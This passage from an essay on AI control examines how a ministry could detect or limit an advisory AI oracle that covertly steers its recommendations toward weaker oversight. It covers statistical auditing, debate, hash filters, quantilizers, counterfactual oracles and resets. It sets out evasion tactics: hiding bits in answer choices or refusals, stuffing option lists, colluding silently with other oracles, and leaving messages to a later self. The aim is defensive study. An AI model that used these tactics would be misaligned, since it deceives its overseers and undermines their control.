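The participants also disagreed about how common dangerous plans are. The proposer expected them to be very rare among acceptable plans, because taking over the world is difficult. The critic answered that computer systems are insecure unless someone works to secure them, so a plan can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. A choice between two random plans raises the risk to only two in a million if one acceptable plan in a million is dangerous, but to 75% if half of them are.

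The transport ministry is closer to the second case, because one in eight neutral histories would contain the three recommendations that left it unable to check its supplier. The ministry has also imposed no constraints, so its oracle chooses freely on every question.

### The price of not knowing the aim

A clerk labels the two acceptable answers to each of the ministry's 1,000 questions A and B, in arbitrary order. If the oracle always gives the answer that serves its aim, it will give A for about half the questions and B for the rest, so a count of the two labels will look fair.

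A labelling marks, for every question, the version of the answer that serves a given aim. An auditor who has the right labelling sees the oracle give the marked answer every time, and gains $\ln 2$ nats from each answer, or $n \ln 2$ from $n$ answers.

An auditor with no idea of the aim has to consider all $2^n$ labellings. As in a search of every subset, the correction is $n \ln 2$ nats, which cancels the evidence exactly. The same thing happens if the auditor treats every labelling $s$ as equally likely and averages the odds factors:

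$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_s \frac{P(\text{history} \mid s)}{2^{-n}} = \frac{1}{2^n}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{-n}} = 1.$$

Only one labelling matches the history and gives it a probability of 1. All the others give it 0, and a neutral oracle gives it $2^{-n}$. The likelihood ratio averaged over all labellings is therefore 1 for any history, so the auditor's odds don't change. A longer record doesn't help, because each new question doubles the number of labellings.

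Real aims are much less varied than this. A one-line rule such as "prefer whatever leaves the ministry less able to check" determines all 1,000 labels. Searching a list of 1,000 suspected aims raises the evidence an auditor needs by only $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. The table shows the average number of relevant answers needed to reach 100 to 1 after accounting for the search.

| Suspected aims on the list | Cost of the search, in nats | Answers needed if the oracle always serves its aim | Answers needed if it does so 60% of the time |
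| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 17 | 570 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 27 | 915 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 37 | 1,260 |
| Every labelling | $n \ln 2$ | Never enough | Never enough |

A long list of aims therefore requires little extra evidence, but it takes more work, because someone has to decide which answer to each question serves each aim. For 1,000 aims and 1,000 questions, that is a million judgements, which would cost about $500 at Clio's price. A billion aims with the same questions would cost about $500 million.

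The audit can detect an aim only if that aim, or one resembling it, is on the auditor's list. Suppose the oracle protects one contractor, and the closest aim on a list of 1,000 is weaker oversight in general. If the two aims favour the same answer on 65% of questions, the auditor sees an apparent 65% tilt and needs about 250 answers to detect it. If they agree on 55%, the auditor needs about 2,300 answers, and if they agree on half, no number is enough. Labelling mistakes also increase the number of answers needed. An auditor who has the right aim but marks the wrong answer 45% of the time would also need about 2,300.

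Knowing that a choice matters is useful even when the choice proves nothing about the oracle. A single choice between two databases is far too little evidence to show a motive, but a laboratory that knows about the weak default can set a password. Similarly, ministry officials who realise that the three recommendations matter in combination can keep the annual inspections without first deciding whether anyone steered them.

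In the database story, the missing knowledge was also easy to get. A security specialist could have added "prefers software with weak default settings" to the list in a minute. The ministry can collect entries from specialists, losing bidders, records of past failures and other AI models. But no list will include an effect that only the oracle understands, and a more capable oracle probably understands more such effects.

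### Patterns found in hindsight

Exactly one labelling matches any given history perfectly, so an auditor who reads the answers first can always describe an aim that the oracle served without exception. Few people would accept an arbitrary list of 1,000 marks as an aim, but plausible aims cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If an auditor tests 1,000 unrelated aims against a neutral oracle's 1,000 answers, the best aim will typically match about 551 of them. An aim chosen in advance would match that well by luck in only about one history in 1,400. The match gives 5.2 nats of evidence for a 55% tilt, but the correction for searching 1,000 aims subtracts 6.9 nats, which more than cancels it.

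A public inquiry faces a harder version of this problem because it works backwards from a known disaster. Suppose there are 200 ways for the ministry to end up in a bad position, each requiring three particular answers, and a neutral oracle would bring about 25 of them in an average year. If one causes a scandal, investigators will find the three answers behind it. Those answers are weak evidence of a plan, even if they look like one, because investigators would have given a similar explanation for any of the other 199.

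Choosing a test after seeing the answers can also clear an oracle that deserves suspicion. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on auditing synthetic data, proves that an analyst who may choose any test after seeing the audit sample can find one that the sample passes perfectly and practically all other data fails. The test counts any data outside the sample as a fault. The paper uses this result to show why unrestricted reuse of an audit sample can't support a guarantee. An oracle's supplier could do something similar less blatantly, by reading the sampled answers and then proposing a definition of harm that excludes them.

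Fixing the aims and labels in advance protects the ministry. If investigators have an idea later, they can add it to next year's list or test it on another ministry's record. For example, if the three recommendations make them suspect that an oracle is weakening oversight, they can fairly test that suspicion on its advice to the health ministry, as long as nobody used that advice to form it.

### When harm has an exact definition

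Even an auditor who knows exactly what counts as harm may be unable to check for it. Computer scientists met this problem decades ago with statistical databases, which answer questions about groups while keeping each person's data secret. An answer about a group may be harmless by itself but expose someone when combined with other answers. Even sophisticated access controls checked each answer separately, and *Secure Databases* (1979) criticized them for ignoring the information a user already had from earlier answers.

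Query auditing is the remedy: an auditor examines all the questions and answers together to see whether they reveal anyone's data. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives a small example that works well with four people. Suppose a database records whether Wen, Xavier, Yara and Zoe each have a certain illness, and someone learns three counts:

- One of Xavier, Yara and Wen has it.
- One of Yara and Zoe has it.
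- One of Xavier and Zoe has it.

The last two counts imply that Xavier and Yara are either both ill or both well. They can't both be ill, because the first count would then be at least two. So Xavier and Yara are well, and Wen and Zoe are ill. Any two of the counts would have left each person's status undetermined.

This is easy to work out with four people but becomes much harder as the database grows. Two sets of values that fit all the answers but differ on Xavier are enough to show that his status is still secret. Showing that the answers expose him requires ruling out every set of values in which his status is different, and with 1,000 people there can be far too many of those to check one by one. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2003 that deciding whether a set of such counts exposes anyone is coNP-complete, so no method can solve every case in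 a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The difficulty depends on the kind of question. If the highest salary among Ann and Bob is $90,000, and the highest among Ann and Carl is $40,000, then Ann earns at most $40,000, so Bob earns $90,000. Auditors can apply this reasoning quickly to any number of maximums, and they can check sums of unrestricted numbers quickly by solving linear equations.

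*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) identifies which kinds of question allow a fast audit when each value comes from a finite set. It shows that the problem is coNP-complete for all other kinds, assuming a conjecture that Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk have since proved. A slight change in the definition of harm can make an easy audit hard. For some kinds of question about an attribute with three possible values, an auditor can quickly tell whether the answers reveal a value exactly, but has no fast way to tell whether they narrow it to two possibilities.

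These are worst-case results, and good software solves many large cases in practice. An auditor can also use a quick, conservative check of whether every person in the database has a partner with the opposite status who appears in exactly the same counts. If so, swapping the partners' values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't expose anyone. A record that fails this check may still be safe, so a database that relies on it will refuse some harmless questions.

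The ministry's problem is harder in most respects. A database auditor has the true data, an exact definition of harm and a fixed set of numbers. The ministry could define harm as losing the ability to check its suppliers, but someone would still have to predict how each combination of recommendations would affect that ability.

### Refusals that give secrets away

An auditor who finds a dangerous combination after the fact is too late to stop it, so it seems better to check each new answer against the earlier ones and refuse it if it would complete a harmful set. But a refusal can also reveal information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, someone asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. Giving the largest number would expose all three only if it were 5, since they would then all have to be 5. The refusal therefore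 reveals all three numbers.

Refusals can also reveal information when combined with later answers. In another of Nissim's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. If the auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, both must be near 0 or both near 100. If the database then answers that the second and third numbers add up to 50, the second can't be near 100. So the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

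In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse by looking only at the questions and the earlier answers, without using the true answer to the new question. The person asking could have made the same decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new. However, the auditor has to refuse more often. In the example with three numbers, it has to refuse the second question whatever the numbers are, because 5 is one of the possible answers. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed a method that avoids the same leak for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

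A refusal with the explanation "this recommendation would complete a harmful set" helps the ministry's officials, because they are the potential victims, whereas in a statistical database the person asking is the adversary. Such refusals become dangerous if the oracle can predict what the filter will block, because it could then get a recommendation blocked to keep an old policy in place, much as it could by disputing other oracles' answers.

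### Experts who judge combinations

Governments also have to decide when harmless items become harmful together, and they mostly rely on people who know what they are protecting. For example, a ship's departure date and its cargo list might each be public but together reveal a military operation. Under the US Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), unclassified items can become classified when someone combines them. Senior officials with written authority to classify information make that decision. They must record it in a guide that tells other staff exactly what is secret, at what level and for how long, and review the guide at least every five years.

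A compilation qualifies for classification if it reveals an association or relationship that none of its parts reveals. The department tells officials not to classify a compilation merely because it gathers a lot of information in one place, unless they can explain how its release would damage national security.

The guide is in effect a list of suspected combinations that experts wrote in advance. The experts start from the secret and ask which public facts would give it away, so they don't have to go through every possible set of documents. The ministry could do the same by listing the abilities it must keep, such as checking a supplier's figures, replacing a supplier or reversing a decision, and asking which recommendations affect each one. Searching a list of 20 abilities takes only 3.0 nats, and the first ability, checking a supplier's figures, would have connected the staffing, contract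 and inspection decisions.

The comparison has limits. An official who protects a secret already knows it, while the ministry may not realise that it depends on an ability until it has lost it. The department's test also works better for combinations with a few distinctive parts than for harm that builds up over many answers. An adviser who agrees slightly too readily 1,000 times reveals no new relationship, but may still leave officials overconfident. The ministry would also have to make someone responsible for effects that cross departments. The department requires the official who approves a guide either to be responsible for the information it covers or to be the senior security official, but in the ministry, staffing, procurement and inspections had three different heads.

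### Asking a second AI to find the flaw

If people can't think of everything that matters, another AI might be able to. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other attacks one of them, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

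This would work well in the database story. The second AI would point out MongoDB's weak default, and the judge could confirm it from the program's documentation without understanding the rest of the plan. The ministry's case is only slightly harder. The second AI could name the three recommendations and explain their joint effect, so the judge would have to consider one combination instead of 166 million triples.

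Early experiments with human debaters and judges dealt with a related kind of deception, in which every claim is correct but together they mislead. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a fix that adds another question to each round about which answer is better, given all the claims so far. The honest debater can then attack the overall impression when no single claim is false.

They found no fix for another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal flaw, but neither debater knows where the flaw is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checks a few steps will almost always find them correct, just as with a sound argument of similar length.

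Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Quick tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a suitable number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think the example is too simple to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form.

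Their evidence from physics questions is more worrying. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater keeps choosing supporting claims that are each probably true if its answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater who built it doesn't know which one.

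Honest arguments could look much the same. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano tried to write out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, which requires the argument to be small, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws.

The statement "this year's record contains no harmful combination" is neither. An oracle defending its record can split the triples into two halves and claim that both are clean. A second AI may have good reason to think something is wrong, for instance because the ministry has become oddly dependent on one supplier. But if it can't tell which half contains the cause, it is in the same position as the opponent who can't factor RSA-2048.

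### Prover-estimator debate

A newer form of debate removes the need to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two AIs different jobs.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the answer is to be right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
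4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
5. At the bottom, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly.

The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover therefore can't gain from a flaw in its own argument unless it can find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will usually pick a true one, so the estimator is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point.

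Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a certain payoff on average if its argument meets the conditions below. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's payoff close to what its correct answers earn, and that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Finally, they show that the prover answers almost all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it.

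The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the human's judgement at the bottom counts as the truth. It also assumes that the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. In a $\rho$-stable argument, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a $\rho$ of 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later joined as co-authors.

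If no stable argument exists, the estimator can defeat a correct claim by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the method rejects a sound argument rather than accepting an unsound one. But it means an honest oracle may be unable to prove that its record is clean.

The computation required also limits how the prover can divide a claim. The estimator's computation grows in proportion to $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step, because it has to account for every combination of true and false subclaims. By this formula, dividing a claim into ten parts takes about 84 million times as much computation per step as dividing it into two.

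Applied to the claim that none of the ministry's 166 million triples is harmful, the method would be worse than checking them all. Halving the set until single triples remain takes 28 steps. Both halves have to be clean at every step, so $\rho$ is 2, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} = \frac{1}{2^{29}},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps. The estimator must keep its own errors smaller than this, and the computing it needs grows with the square of the precision. Even if we ignore all other factors, that means about $2^{58}$, or $3 \times 10^{17}$, calls to the prover.

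Prover-estimator debate is more promising for harm that builds up over many answers. A claim such as "the oracle's advice on suppliers was balanced overall" is like the claim about the drug studies, because a few mistaken judgements can't overturn it. Debate could therefore help check such claims when there are too many answers for people to read, but it offers little help in ruling out one harmful combination among millions.

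The judge must also be able to recognise harm in the final claim. A human judge can check which password a database uses, but may be as unsure at the end of the debate as at the beginning whether three recommendations will leave the ministry helpless in five years.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that AIs can reach the correct verdict in a debate and still have a choice of which correct arguments to use, so a guarantee about verdicts does not cover that choice.

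## Limiting the oracle's choices so that its history can be checked

The audits described so far examine the answer history after the oracle has produced it. The operator, meaning whoever runs the oracle, can also act earlier, by leaving the oracle fewer acceptable answers to choose from or by choosing among them at random itself. Either way, there is less selection by the oracle for an auditor to find. For example, if a ministry tosses a coin to choose between two equally good bidders, it doesn't have to wonder whether its oracle favoured one of them.

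Such measures limit steering, but they don't prevent bad luck. Coin tosses would have had a one-in-eight chance of giving the transport ministry the same three harmful recommendations.

### A random filter on answers

The proposal that started the argument about MongoDB uses a random filter and is meant for tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a proof. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable answers and $D$ the subset of dangerous ones, which an untrustworthy oracle might pick to serve some other goal.

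1. The operator picks a hash function at random. This is a rule that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to $m-1$.
2. The oracle has to find an answer that solves the task and whose number is 0.
3. A program checks both conditions and discards any answer that fails either.

The operator draws the hash from a family in which every answer is equally likely to get any number, and the numbers of any two answers are independent. Each answer therefore passes with probability $1/m$. Adding this up over the dangerous answers gives

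$$P(\text{a dangerous answer passes}) \le \frac{|D|}{m}.$$

On average $|S|/m$ acceptable answers pass, and the chance that none does is below $m/|S|$.

Suppose there are $10^{12}$ acceptable answers, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and $m$ is $10^7$. The chance that any dangerous answer passes is at most 1 in 10,000. About 100,000 acceptable answers pass, and the chance that none passes is below 1 in 100,000.

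The oracle needs to know the hash to search for an answer that passes. Knowing it gives the oracle little advantage, because it can't change which answers pass. But an oracle with no shortcut would have to produce about ten million acceptable answers to find one that passes, so the operator may need a more capable oracle than the task alone would require.

The operator must also choose $m$ without knowing the size of either set. The proposer suggests estimating $|S|$ from similar, easier problems with known solutions, and expects the gap between $|D|$ and $|S|$ to be wide enough for a rough estimate. Differences in wording can spoil such an estimate. If an answer has 40 places where either of two phrasings works, both sets become about $10^{12}$ times as large. With $m$ still at $10^7$, about 100 million versions of the dangerous answers would pass. The operator can raise $m$ by the same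 factor, or allow only one way of writing each solution.

Even in the original example, the oracle can choose among 100,000 answers, or 16.6 bits of choice, down from 39.9. That is more than enough to hide part of a message. Raising $m$ to $10^{11}$ would leave about ten acceptable answers, or 3.3 bits, and would cut the chance of a dangerous answer to at most 1 in 100 million. The operator should therefore set $m$ as high as the oracle can handle.

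### From one answer to a history

The proposal covers one answer at a time. The extension below applies the same counting argument to a whole history, but it is not part of the proposal.

Suppose the operator draws a new, independent hash for each of $n$ questions. Any given sequence of answers passes all of them with probability $1/m^n$. If $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the set of dangerous sequences, then

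$$P(\text{a dangerous sequence passes}) \le \frac{|\mathcal{D}_n|}{m^n}.$$

The operator therefore needs the number of dangerous sequences to be far smaller than $m^n$. Having few dangerous answers to each question doesn't guarantee this, because a sequence can be dangerous even if none of its answers is dangerous on its own.

To see how demanding the condition is, suppose that a harmful plan can use any of a fraction $p$ of the acceptable answers to each question. There are then $(p|S|)^n$ dangerous sequences, and the bound becomes

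$$\left(\frac{p\,|S|}{m}\right)^n.$$

This is small only if $p$ is below $m/|S|$. With 100,000 acceptable answers left per question, the hashes stop only plans that need an answer rarer than 1 in 100,000 at every step. An oracle that hides one bit in each answer can use half of the acceptable answers each time, so it has about 50,000 to choose from for each bit.

The ministry's three recommendations fail the condition just as badly. Suppose its oracle writes in prose and has $10^{12}$ acceptable answers to each question, half of which recommend the option with weaker oversight. Then there are about $10^{35}$ harmful triples, while the limit, $m^3$, is $10^{21}$.

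The bound is useless when applied to whole histories of 1,000 answers, because a harmful triple of answers leaves the other 997 free and so appears in an enormous number of histories. It is better to apply the bound to each set of three questions and add up the results. The total for all 166 million sets stays below 1 in 10,000 if the sets average fewer than about 600 million harmful combinations of answers, out of $10^{36}$ each.

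Harm that takes precise engineering might be this rare. The proposer's example is a hidden program flaw that works only in combination with an obscure bug in other software. The proposer expects very few of the valid ways of writing the program to contain such a flaw. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar assumption about rarity. The assumption doesn't hold for the ministry's loss of oversight, which chance alone can easily produce.

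The method is also poorly suited to ambitious requests. One participant in the forum discussion doubted that dangerous answers would be rare among plans ambitious enough to change who holds power in the world, because most such plans involve technology that could be used to take over. The proposer agreed that the method suits only goals for which most acceptable answers are safe.

### The choice to say nothing

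An oracle that can't get a dangerous answer past the filter can still send up to one bit per question by choosing whether to answer. A commenter on the proposal wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way. The ministry's oracle would need about eight years to send that much. The operator should also release every result after a fixed time, so that the oracle can't send more bits by answering early or late.

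Refusals become more dangerous if the operator responds by trying again. If the operator keeps $m$ at $10^7$ and draws a new hash after each refusal, the oracle can keep refusing until a hash lets a dangerous answer through. In 10,000 attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of getting such a hash. Lowering $m$ is worse, because at 1,000 a single hash gives the oracle about the same chance, and at 100 a dangerous answer is almost certain to pass.

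Auditors can count refusals much more easily than they can judge recommendations. In the example, the oracle would lack an acceptable answer by chance less than once in 100,000 questions. A refusal therefore means that the oracle withheld an answer or failed to find one, or that the operator overestimated $|S|$. If the operator retires any oracle that declines more than ten of 1,000 questions, its refusals can carry at most 78 bits instead of 1,000. The operator can also put refused questions to other oracles, but the proposer warns that this fails if all sufficiently capable oracles adopt the same strategy of withholding answers.

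An earlier scheme was meant to leave the oracle no choice at all. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano imagined asking a hostile AI for a proof. The AI submits its proof to an automatic filter, and people see only a "yes" or "no", always after the same delay. They ask whether there is a proof of a certain length, then whether one starts with 0, and so on, until they have pieced together the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs.

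That takes about two questions for each bit of the proof. A faster version adds random constraints that each rule out half of all proofs, and searches for the number of constraints that leaves just one. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof of length one trillion. Each question goes to a new AI. People release it somewhere harmless if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails. The filter outputs "yes" only if the AI gives a valid proof, so an AI can deceive people only by withholding one.

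If this worked, comparing several oracles would also be far more useful. Honest oracles would all have to give the one answer that passes, so any disagreement would mean that an oracle had failed or was holding something back.

Commenters objected that AIs in the same position could predict one another and all keep quiet without exchanging messages. The search would then stop with too few constraints, leaving the last AI many proofs to choose from. Christiano replied that no AI would accept destruction to benefit a later one, but he eventually added a note to the post saying the scheme doesn't work at all.

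### Random draws by the operator

The operator can also ask for several acceptable answers and draw one at random. This resembles the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's design for software that picks a good option at random instead of searching for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains the motivation with the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

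A 1% quantilizer starts with a trusted source of options, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top 1%. It can't pick any option more than 100 times as often as the source would. If the source produces a disastrous option one time in a million, the quantilizer picks one at most one time in 10,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A single pick is very likely to be safe, but the ministry picks 1,000 times a year. If one apple in 10,000 is rotten, the ministry has about a 10% chance of picking at least one rotten apple in a year. The guarantee also weakens when harm takes several answers. A quantilizer that picks from the top half each time can make a particular combination of three answers up to eight times as likely, which is enough to raise the ministry's one-in-eight chance to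 a certainty.

An untrusted oracle can also bias the result through the options it supplies. Suppose there are 20 acceptable ways to inspect a contractor, ten of them lax, and the ministry asks for a list of five. The oracle can list five lax ones, so that any draw gives a lax result. It could also list one strict scheme and four versions of the same lax one, which gives the lax scheme an 80% chance of being drawn. To prevent this, reviewers can merge near-duplicates before the draw and add options from officials or a second oracle.

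A list also gives the oracle more room to hide a message. It can choose five options from 20 in 15,504 ways, which is 13.9 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for a single option. Officials should therefore see only the option the ministry draws. The auditor should see the whole list, because it is better evidence of steering than a single answer. An oracle that listed options at random would name five lax ones only 1.6% of the time. If a steering oracle would always name lax options, one such list multiplies the odds of steering by about 60, while a single lax answer doubles them.

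The auditor doesn't need to test the draw statistically, as long as the ministry uses its own dice and records the result. But to test the lists, the auditor still needs to know what a neutral oracle would have listed.

When the acceptable options aren't equally good, a random draw yields less on average than the best option. If their benefits range evenly from £6 million to £10 million, the average is £8 million, £2 million less than the best. Separate draws can also produce decisions that don't fit together, such as keeping the modelling team in March and paying a contractor for the same work in June. The ministry could instead ask for plans that each cover all three decisions, and draw one of those. Its reviewers would then see the three recommendations side by side, which they never did in the original history.

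### Short answer lists and fixed formats

If the operator writes the list of permitted answers, the oracle can't leave anything off it. This is how Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle works. In the most extreme version, the oracle can answer only yes or no. The ministry could use tick-box forms and round all forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points.

Rounding a forecast reduces the information it can carry, with little loss of accuracy. A forecast to one decimal place, such as 63.7%, can take 1,001 values, which is almost 10 bits. Rounding it to the nearest ten points leaves 11 values, or 3.5 bits. If the original forecast was the true probability, rounding adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The loss matters more near certainty, because a 4% chance that a tunnel will collapse would become 0%. The ministry would need finer steps for rare disasters.

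Short answers make counts and drift charts easier to produce and more reliable, because a person can label each box once instead of interpreting 500 words every time. But officials lose the reasons behind the advice, which they may need to notice a mistake. The ministry can have the oracle write its reasons separately and let only auditors read them, though then nobody in the relevant department can check the advice against what they know.

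Making the oracle answer on a form doesn't stop it from choosing among acceptable answers, which is what hurt the ministry. All three recommendations would fit in the form's boxes, and each box would still allow another acceptable answer.

A question can also be unsuitable for a short list of answers because the oracle's answer changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in the list as a point of comparison. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had left its answer blank. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

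One proposal for advice that is hard to judge even afterwards is to compare it with random choices. For example, people ask the oracle which research project on a list to fund, then fund both its choice and another project drawn at random. They reward the oracle by how much better its project does. The random project costs money, but it gives auditors a control group. If the oracle's choices do no better than random ones over many rounds, either it doesn't know much about research or it isn't choosing the projects it expects to do best.

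### Forecasts that affect the outcome

The operator can remove the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, does this through its reward:

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o).$$

Here $o$ is the oracle's forecast, $F$ is the quantity it predicts, and $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. $I_E$ is 1 if a random event hides the forecast from everyone, and 0 otherwise. When the forecast is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. When people read the forecast, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. Since only hidden forecasts are scored, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its forecast.

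Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast raised profits. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6. The published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

If the ministry hid 1% of the oracle's answers, about ten a year would go unread. The auditor could then test the oracle's accuracy on outcomes that its answers can't have influenced, though ten a year are too few to reveal anything subtle.

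Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question describes the wrong world, because whoever asks it is going to read the answer. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people lay down in advance. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set $C$, and let $f(\emptyset)$ be the probability if it announces nothing. The answer has to satisfy

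$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

The equation means that if readers narrow the answer down to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting probability will still be in the set, and that every probability in the set can come about in this way. Several sets may satisfy the equation, but a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest one, which the oracle reports. To find it, a computer starts with $f(\emptyset)$ and repeatedly adds the reaction to every part of the set so far.

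In Heitzig's founder example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate once announced. By his formula, announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 23%, and so on down to 10%. If the oracle may report only an unbroken range, and a range never provokes a stronger reaction than some single figure within it would, the answer is 10% to 40%.

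A wide range may also unsettle investors, and Heitzig works through a case in which this pulls the outcome back towards 40%. If the oracle is allowed to report any set, the smallest one then runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. An alternative rule, which requires the answer to include every self-fulfilling forecast, gives 10% to 90%. That range is even-handed but too wide to help the founder much with any decision.

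People choose between these rules before the oracle answers, so the oracle can't use the choice to steer. But it still has to estimate how people would react to each possible announcement, and people hear only one. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. A dishonest or mistaken estimate could matter a great deal. In the simple version, a baseline of 79% gives an answer of 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% gives 81% to 90%.

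The auditor's job does become simpler, because anyone with the estimated reactions can rerun the calculation, and a different result means that somebody broke the rule. The auditor can then concentrate on the estimates. Bengio and colleagues handle the same problem with separate software that picks one of the self-fulfilling forecasts by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. The founder gets a single number, but it depends on the operator's idea of harm. Neither approach helps the ministry choose between two bidders, because that choice isn't a forecast.

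### Fixing the questions in advance

The ministry could write all its questions in January and read no answers until the oracle had finished the whole list. The oracle's advice in March could then not influence what officials ask in June. The auditor could put the same list to saved copies and to other oracles, and chart drift from year to year without adjusting for a changing mix of questions.

An oracle that sees the whole list can still plan across it, and one that follows a simple rule doesn't need to plan. The ministry would also lose much of the value of having an adviser, because many of its questions depend on earlier decisions. It could prepare questions for every possibility, but three two-way decisions in a row would need seven questions, and ten would need 1,023.

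A compromise is to fix 200 questions in advance and let officials ask the other 800 as the need arises. The oracle should have no part in writing the fixed questions. If its answers lean towards weaker oversight only on the other 800, the auditor should look at how those questions came about.

### Resetting the oracle between answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested resetting an oracle after each answer, so that it has no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues build this into their design by making their predictor's output depend only on the current question.

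A reset stops the oracle from adjusting an answer to fit its earlier ones, for example to complete a pattern. But the oracle doesn't need to remember those answers to follow a one-line rule it learned in training, and it can expect every other copy to follow the same rule.

The oracle can also regain memory through the questions it is asked. When officials ask in June which bidder to choose, they will probably attach the March decision to buy in the modelling. If they also paste in the oracle's earlier advice, the oracle can use that advice to leave messages for its later self. The operator can reduce this risk by giving the oracle a short factual summary written by someone other than the oracle. That takes staff time, and the oracle's advice may get worse if the summary leaves out something important. Without memory, the oracle may also contradict itself from one month to the next, which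 will annoy officials but can be useful to an auditor.

Resets help the auditor most with combinations of answers. To see how an oracle with memory would answer a question in October, the auditor must first give a copy everything the oracle received earlier that year. A copy of a reset oracle needs only the October question and the documents that came with it, so the auditor can ask each of the year's questions 100 times and learn roughly how often the oracle gives each answer.

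If the questions and documents stay the same, the answers are also independent of one another. The auditor can then multiply the separate chances of any three answers to get the chance of all three together, so 1,000 measured frequencies are enough to cover all 166 million triples. If the oracle gave each of the ministry's three recommendations 90% of the time, it would give all three 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% if each were a coin toss. The auditor could not have learned this from the real year, which happened only once, but still can't tell from the figure alone whether the oracle has an aim or a harmless habit.
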